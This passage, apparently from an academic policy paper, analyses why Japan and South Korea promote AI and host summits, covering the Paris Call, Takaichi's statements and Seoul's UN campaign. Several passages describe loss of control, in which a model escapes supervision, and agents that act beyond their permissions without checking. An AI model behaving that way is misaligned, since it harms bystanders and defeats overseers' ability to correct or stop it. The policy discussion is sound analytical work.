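The alliance with the United States helps explain how South Korea promotes AI. Draudt-Véjares and Lee argue that Seoul has aligned itself with Washington to gain leverage by supplying what American companies can't easily get elsewhere. Samsung and SK Hynix make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and in October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 GPUs by 2030. Washington and Seoul agreed that month to cooperate in areas ranging from chips to standards. Draudt-Véjares and Lee also warn that this strategy would leave South Korea without a reliable partner if the United States withdrew from the region.

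Fear of losing access best explains the size of the newest projects. Bae estimated that a model in the same class as Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's latest GPUs, some 14 to 20 times what the government was giving each domestic developer. On 20 July he was still trying to persuade the rest of the government to pay for them, and by early September the money was in the proposed budget. Between those dates, Ha used the American restrictions on Mythos 5 to argue that South Korea must be able to make frontier models itself, because export controls could return at any time (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). But this fear can't explain why the policy began, because the national model project was already a year old when the restrictions came, and Japan's cabinet had written about autonomy in December 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic was discussing Mythos.

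China matters to both countries, but indirectly. The United States and China have more than 90 percent of the world's computing power, according to Draudt-Véjares and Lee, and neither Tokyo nor Seoul expects to overtake them. Bae worries that South Korea could lose access to Chinese models as well as American ones. Chinese developers now let anyone download many of their models, but if they stopped and the Americans also restricted theirs, South Korea would have no fallback.

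Japan and South Korea are, however, competing with each other, because Japan wants to rank next after the United States and China, and South Korea wants to be in the top three. These goals suggest that status matters to both governments, as the status thesis would predict. But the ranking they now care about is in AI capability, and a country could be third in chips and models with almost no say in the rules. Their goals are therefore only indirect evidence that either government hosted its summit to gain standing as a rule-maker.

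A change of leader partly explains the later promotion of AI in South Korea, but explains very little of it in Japan. South Korea's AI spending jumped in the first full budget after Lee took office, and both of his leading AI officials came from companies that build models. Yet he inherited the goal of third place in AI from Yoon, who had inherited a similar one from Moon. Japan's current prime minister was the science minister when the Hiroshima process began, and she was already worried about the country's competitiveness.

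Long-standing industrial policy therefore best explains why both governments promote AI, and newer events explain why they now do so on such a scale. This is good evidence for the status thesis's claim that there was no retreat.

### What the status thesis did not predict

The rise in concern about security in 2026 is harder to explain. If priorities had stayed the same, Japan would not have rewritten its AI plan so soon, ordered tests of frontier models or begun to review a law that had been fully in force for less than a year. Neither a desire for standing nor weak conviction about frontier risk would lead us to expect these steps.

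A defender of the thesis could reply that cyber defence is ordinary security policy, unrelated to frontier risk. This is partly true of the October hacking wave, but large cyberattacks are among the severe harms that concerned the Bletchley governments, and Japanese officials were responding to a particular frontier model. The better reply is that the thesis concerns what the governments believed in 2023 and 2024. A government can host a summit for prestige and become frightened two years later. If we accept this, the thesis survives, but only with the narrower conclusion that promotion has continued while the governments' view of the risk has changed.

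The events of 2026 even give the thesis some support, because they show how the Japanese government behaves when a frontier model alarms it. Officials discussed a specific model, met within weeks, protected specific industries and gave the safety institute specific work. They did nothing comparable in 2023, which suggests that they were not very alarmed then. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models of 2023 could not do what Mythos can, and a government might sincerely have believed in a future danger without seeing any emergency. But such a government would probably have built up its safety institute early, and Japan left its institute weak for almost two years.

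### Attack, dependence and loss of control

Officials who call frontier AI dangerous may fear an attack, in which someone uses a model against their country; dependence, in which a foreign government or company cuts off a model their country relies on; or loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who cannot stop it.

The first two fears are good reasons for promotion. A country that expects AI-driven cyberattacks will want powerful models to defend itself, and one that worries about dependence will want to build them at home. Concern and promotion could therefore grow together in 2026 without contradiction. But a government that fears losing control has a reason to delay its own frontier model until it knows how to test it, because that model would be one more system that might escape supervision.

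Japan's second plan is mainly about attack and dependence. Takaichi has also spoken about loss of control, but the closest the plan's account of the risks comes to this is "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions". The plan does call for developers to build control functions into models, and it covers how people could supervise agents and remain responsible for decisions. But it lists "AI creating AI" among recent technical advances without suggesting that it might be dangerous, whereas under the Hiroshima code, developers should treat models that train other models as a possible risk.

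In South Korea, Bae's statements in July were also about attack and dependence. Kim Myung-joo, the director of the safety institute, has said more than any other official there about AI acting on its own. In an interview with ZDNet Korea in November 2026, he warned that an agent could cause harm even when nobody meant to misuse it, for example if it had wider permissions than its user realised and carried on without checking. The victims might be people who had never used AI. Kim wants a person to approve any action that would be hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. He also wants separate AI systems to monitor agents while they work, and logs that investigators can use to find out why something went wrong.

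Kim's examples are a mild form of loss of control, since the agent goes beyond its instructions but its user can presumably still switch it off. They are still closer to the third fear than anything Bae or Ha said that summer. Kim has little power to act on such cases, because his institute can only give its findings to the developer and the government, which then decide whether to release a model or restrict what it can do. For the frontier model that South Korea plans to start building in 2027, the government will take part in that decision as both regulator and shareholder.

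## How the two governments acted at other countries' meetings and in later bids to host

If Japan or South Korea wanted only standing, it would have less reason to send a senior minister or accept a burdensome promise at a summit in another country, because the host gets most of the attention. If it was concerned about frontier risk, it would have as much reason as at home, because a promise made in Paris reduces the danger as much as one made in Seoul.

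The test has a weakness, because a government gives up almost nothing by signing a voluntary text. Guests also gain some recognition, since journalists and other governments read the list of signatories. In the earlier inequality, the burden of signing such a text (*c*) therefore rarely exceeds the recognition it brings (*s*). It is more useful to look at whom a government sends, what its delegates say and what the government does afterwards.

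Japan has usually sent lower-ranking representatives to other countries' AI summits. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）* ("Response to the LDP AI and Web3 Subcommittee's Proposals"), a set of slides from early 2026, compares who attended the Bletchley, Seoul and 2025 Paris summits in person from the G7 members, the EU, India, China and South Korea. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, a post below minister, to all three, and was the only government in the comparison that never sent a minister or a leader. South Korea sent its science minister to Bletchley and Paris.

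Japan has some excuses for its thin delegations. Kishida joined Bletchley online and sent a video message to Seoul, and Japan's parliament was sitting during all three summits, which makes it hard for ministers to travel. But the status thesis predicts thin delegations to other countries' summits, especially from a government whose officials drew up the comparison while planning their own summit. Japan did endorse the 2025 Paris statement, which the United States and Britain rejected.

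The slides also show that Japan's safety institute leads joint testing in the international network of safety institutes, which brings little publicity. Yet the officials admit that the institute lacked the staff and equipment to evaluate models by itself, and that some of the safety data it gave other countries under its own name came from the National Institute of Informatics. This division of labour is reasonable for a small institute, but it also gave Japan a leading role in testing before its institute could do much testing.

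### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to discuss the safety of the most advanced models. The meeting produced a declaration with three commitments, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government also published the full text on Government.nl, as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

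The first commitment is a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

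The second commitment is about accountability. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, even during training or internal use.

Under the third, governments and companies will share information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other warning signs. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including AI company employees, who should not have to fear retaliation.

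The Paris signatories go into more detail than the Seoul ministers did about how to deal with a model that evades human oversight, but their commitments leave them plenty of discretion. They must comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in countries without such standards. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks force, and the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. In Seoul, each company at least had to set its own limit.

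### Did Japan sign?

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The lists also differ on Sakana AI, an AI company based in Tokyo.

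| Source | Date in November 2026 | Countries | Japan | South Korea | Sakana AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada | 9 | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Government.nl | 10 | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Stanciuc | 10 | 6 | No | No | Yes |

A day later, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationalen Regeln aber nicht zu* ("Japan's Prime Minister Calls for More AI Safety but Does Not Agree to International Rules") that Takaichi had not signed.

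She probably did sign, or someone signed for her. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, so most likely Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone joined after the first list went out, and both journalists relied on that list. But Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list, and it should still be there if that list were simply a later version. An official could instead have confused the company with its country and listed Japan by mistake, since only the Dutch list, of the two official ones, includes Japan.

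### What Takaichi told the meeting

Takaichi joined the Paris meeting by video. According to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said the most advanced AI was creating new security challenges, such as loss of control and its use in cyberattacks, and that countries had to cooperate because the effects crossed borders. She also wanted more international discussion of how to encourage innovation while dealing with risk, and said Japan aimed to host an AI summit soon.

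Takaichi publicised Japan's project but also mentioned loss of control, which suggests that the Japanese government's view of frontier risk has changed since 2023, in keeping with the revision of its AI plan in July. Loss of control was also on the agenda when Kishida was a guest at Bletchley, but his officials recorded only that he had publicised the Hiroshima process. This makes it less likely that Takaichi mentioned it only out of courtesy, though it was one of her host's themes.

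Takaichi's own statements became more specific during 2026. In her March message to the Hiroshima Friends Group, which a vice-minister read out, she said she wanted to minimise the risks of AI, "including information security", and recalled that as a minister in 2016 she had proposed international discussion of AI principles. She had used similar language about safe and trustworthy AI a month earlier at the Delhi summit, in *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit* (Takaichi, 2026).

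By the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June, Takaichi was talking about frontier models. The leaders discussed AI on 17 June over a working lunch of about 110 minutes with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that she called it important to address "the serious risks posed by frontier AI" as well as the opportunities. The summary doesn't explain what those risks are, though it also mentions children's safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure such as banks, telecommunications and electricity. She spent at least as much time on Japan's investment plans, its manufacturing data and its wish to host a summit.

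### One signature and two motives

If Takaichi wanted only standing, she had good reason to join Macron's meeting and sign his declaration. Macron had welcomed and supported her wish to host a summit in a joint statement on AI in the spring, so she owed him a favour and may have hoped for further help. The meeting also let her announce her plan to an audience of leaders and executives. Signing the declaration brought her less, because the Paris Call names the Hiroshima process first among the efforts it builds on, and Japan had that recognition whether or not it signed.

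If she was convinced of frontier risk, she also had good reason to sign and to speak as she did. In the same joint statement, she and Macron had agreed to deepen cooperation on the safety and security risks of models that greatly affect society, and to promote joint research between the two countries' safety institutes, work that attracts few headlines. Japan also seems to have signed a text that the United States did not, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Differing from Washington may put an ally at a small disadvantage, but Canada, Norway and the Netherlands were willing to do so too.

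Jiji reported the speech and the summit plan but did not mention a signature. The omission is weak evidence about motive, because a government that signed for credit would normally make sure its own press knew, and one that took the commitments seriously might also have wanted to publicise them.

How much the signature burdens Japan depends on what its government does next. The AI Promotion Act has no requirement for developers to report incidents, no clear rule on who pays for large-scale damage, and no channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. The government is already reviewing the Act, so it could add all three. The wording about recognised standards would probably also allow it to point to existing guidelines and change nothing, in which case signing would have placed very little burden on Japan.

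### Japan's bid for a summit

The plan that Takaichi announced in Paris was almost a year old. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* reports that at a meeting on 19 December 2025 she told government agencies to work towards holding a summit in Japan as early as possible, where officials and researchers from around the world would discuss issues including AI's risks. She also told the meeting that "AI will dictate our national power", and she wanted the government and companies to "launch a counteroffensive".

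Along with the summit, she told her ministers that day to aim for a safety institute of 200 people, as large as Britain's. Her party had proposed 60. An institute of that size would cost much more than making a speech. A wish for standing alone might still explain it, because the Cabinet Office's slides also justify a stronger institute by Japan's need to take the lead in making international rules.

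In its plan for the summit, the Cabinet Office openly explains why Japan should host. It calls it extremely important for Japan to show leadership and presence as chair, so that Japan can become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It expects a summit to strengthen Japan's presence by spreading the Hiroshima process, and hopes it will attract foreign companies, skilled people and investment and make the Japanese public more interested in using AI. The closest it comes to listing safety as a benefit is the phrase "trustworthy AI".

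The Japanese government decided to host the summit before deciding what it wanted other countries to agree to. It left the topics to be settled later, along with the budget, the city and the guests. Officials had to write a planning document that would persuade other ministries, which may care more about investment than about pathogens, and they could hardly fix the agenda of a meeting years away. Even so, the document is some of the best evidence for the motive premise in Japan's case, because it explicitly gives standing as a purpose. However, it concerns the summit Japan wants now, and Japan's motives in 2023 may have been different.

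"As early as possible" meant 2028 or later, the Cabinet Office's target, because Switzerland is to host in 2027. The office had also heard that other countries were interested in hosting. If Japan's leaders are alarmed by today's models, they can't wait until 2028 and will have to act at other countries' meetings, as Takaichi began to do in Paris.

### South Korea's absence from the Paris lists

South Korea is on neither official list of signatories to the Paris Call. Its absence on 10 November doesn't prove that it refused, because the declaration remained open and the lists don't show whether it attended, declined or planned to join later. No South Korean company is on the lists either, although Naver and Samsung Electronics had signed the companies' commitments in Seoul. Nicolas Miailhe, who had urged South Korea to build coalitions around shared safety tests, signed for his own group,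 AI Safety Connect.

If Seoul did decline, a quarrel with France is an unlikely reason. Lee Jae-myung had met Macron in Paris two months earlier, and their governments agreed 16 documents on subjects from defence to AI and nuclear power (김, 2026, *한-프랑스, 협력문건 16건 채택…국방서 AI·원자력까지 '전방위' 공조*, "South Korea and France Adopt 16 Cooperation Documents"). Seoul may have preferred to stay close to Washington. The two had agreed in October 2025 to develop "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to Orta, but several other American allies signed. Perhaps the government also hesitated because it will soon own part of a frontier developer, which would have to accept outside evaluation and shutdown mechanisms. The lists do not support any of these explanations over the others.

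If South Korea deliberately refused to sign the Paris Call, that would count against both the view that it hosted for status and the view that it fears frontier AI. The Paris Call cites the companies' commitments from the Seoul summit, so signing would have been an easy way to remind people of South Korea's role. Signing would also have required less change from South Korea than from Japan, because Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act already puts some similar duties on frontier developers. Until Seoul explains its absence, a late invitation or slow paperwork is as plausible as any other explanation.

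The Paris Call also mentions a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026 and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It doesn't list who took part in either, so it isn't evidence of what Japan or South Korea did. Neither country had a seat on the Council in 2026, so neither could have voted there.

### The APEC initiative

South Korea chaired APEC, a group of 21 Asia-Pacific economies, in 2025. At the leaders' meeting in Gyeongju that autumn, members adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. Its stated aim is to harness the "transformative potential of AI" while acknowledging that members have different policies. Orta observes that, unlike earlier G7 declarations, the initiative does not directly address regulation.

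She also calls it the first documented agreement on AI that both the United States and China endorsed, but both had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which was about frontier risk, in 2023. South Korea brought the two countries together again, but on a less demanding subject.

South Korean officials presented the APEC agenda as a response to "new challenges such as climate change and technology development" that the region had to face together (Draudt-Véjares, 2025, *South Korea's APEC Moment*). Draudt-Véjares herself thinks Seoul wanted to secure its supply chains, position itself as a maker of technological rules and depend less on the United States and China. She thinks its AI law could serve as a model for smaller economies that can't write one from scratch. She attributes South Korea's actions to commercial interests and a desire for standing and influence over rules, and does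 not include concern about frontier risk among its motives.

As chair, however, South Korea could not have got much more. APEC works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia, so no text with enforceable duties for frontier developers would have survived. South Korea could still have asked members to share test methods or report serious incidents, as the Paris signatories later did. The initiative avoids regulation, but this is weak evidence of low conviction, and even weaker evidence about Yoon's government, which had lost power months before the Gyeongju meeting.

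### The campaign for a UN body

Lee's government has also revived one of Yoon's ambitions in a different form. In 2023, Yoon proposed a new international AI organisation under the UN. By March 2026, South Korea was trying to host UN work on AI and had signed a letter of intent with six UN agencies, which deal with labour, health, food aid, development, migration and telecommunications. The government then put the campaign under a committee led by the prime minister, according to Breeze in Busan's *South Korea’s UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026).

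The letter doesn't create an institution. When it was signed, Seoul had no agreement on a headquarters, had not chosen a city and had published no plan for what the agencies would do there. *Breeze in Busan*, a local news outlet, expects South Korea to seek applied work such as training, demonstration projects and help for governments with little AI expertise. Such work could prevent harm, for example by teaching a health ministry how to check a diagnostic system. But none of the six agencies specialises in testing frontier models, so a centre built around their work would reduce frontier risk only indirectly.

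Yoon's proposal could have given South Korea a say in new rules. Hosting offices for existing agencies would bring prestige, jobs and regular contact with officials who write rules elsewhere, but might not give it any influence over those rules. *Breeze in Busan* interprets the campaign as part of a wish to be recognized as a country that helps govern technology as well as manufacturing it. That is close to the definition of standing, though it is the outlet's interpretation and not an official's statement.

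The campaign also involves large commitments that don't indicate fear of frontier AI. A host has to provide money, legal immunity for the institution and its staff, and conditions in which they can work independently. South Korea has done this before, for the Green Climate Fund in Songdo. If it does so again for a centre that does little about frontier models, *r* will be close to zero, and *s* must be large enough to justify the commitment.

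South Korea's ambassador has co-chaired the UN's dialogue on AI governance since October 2026, and can use that role to propose that members discuss shared tests or the reporting of serious incidents. This is easier than bringing an agency to Korea, and the ambassador can do it whether or not one moves there.
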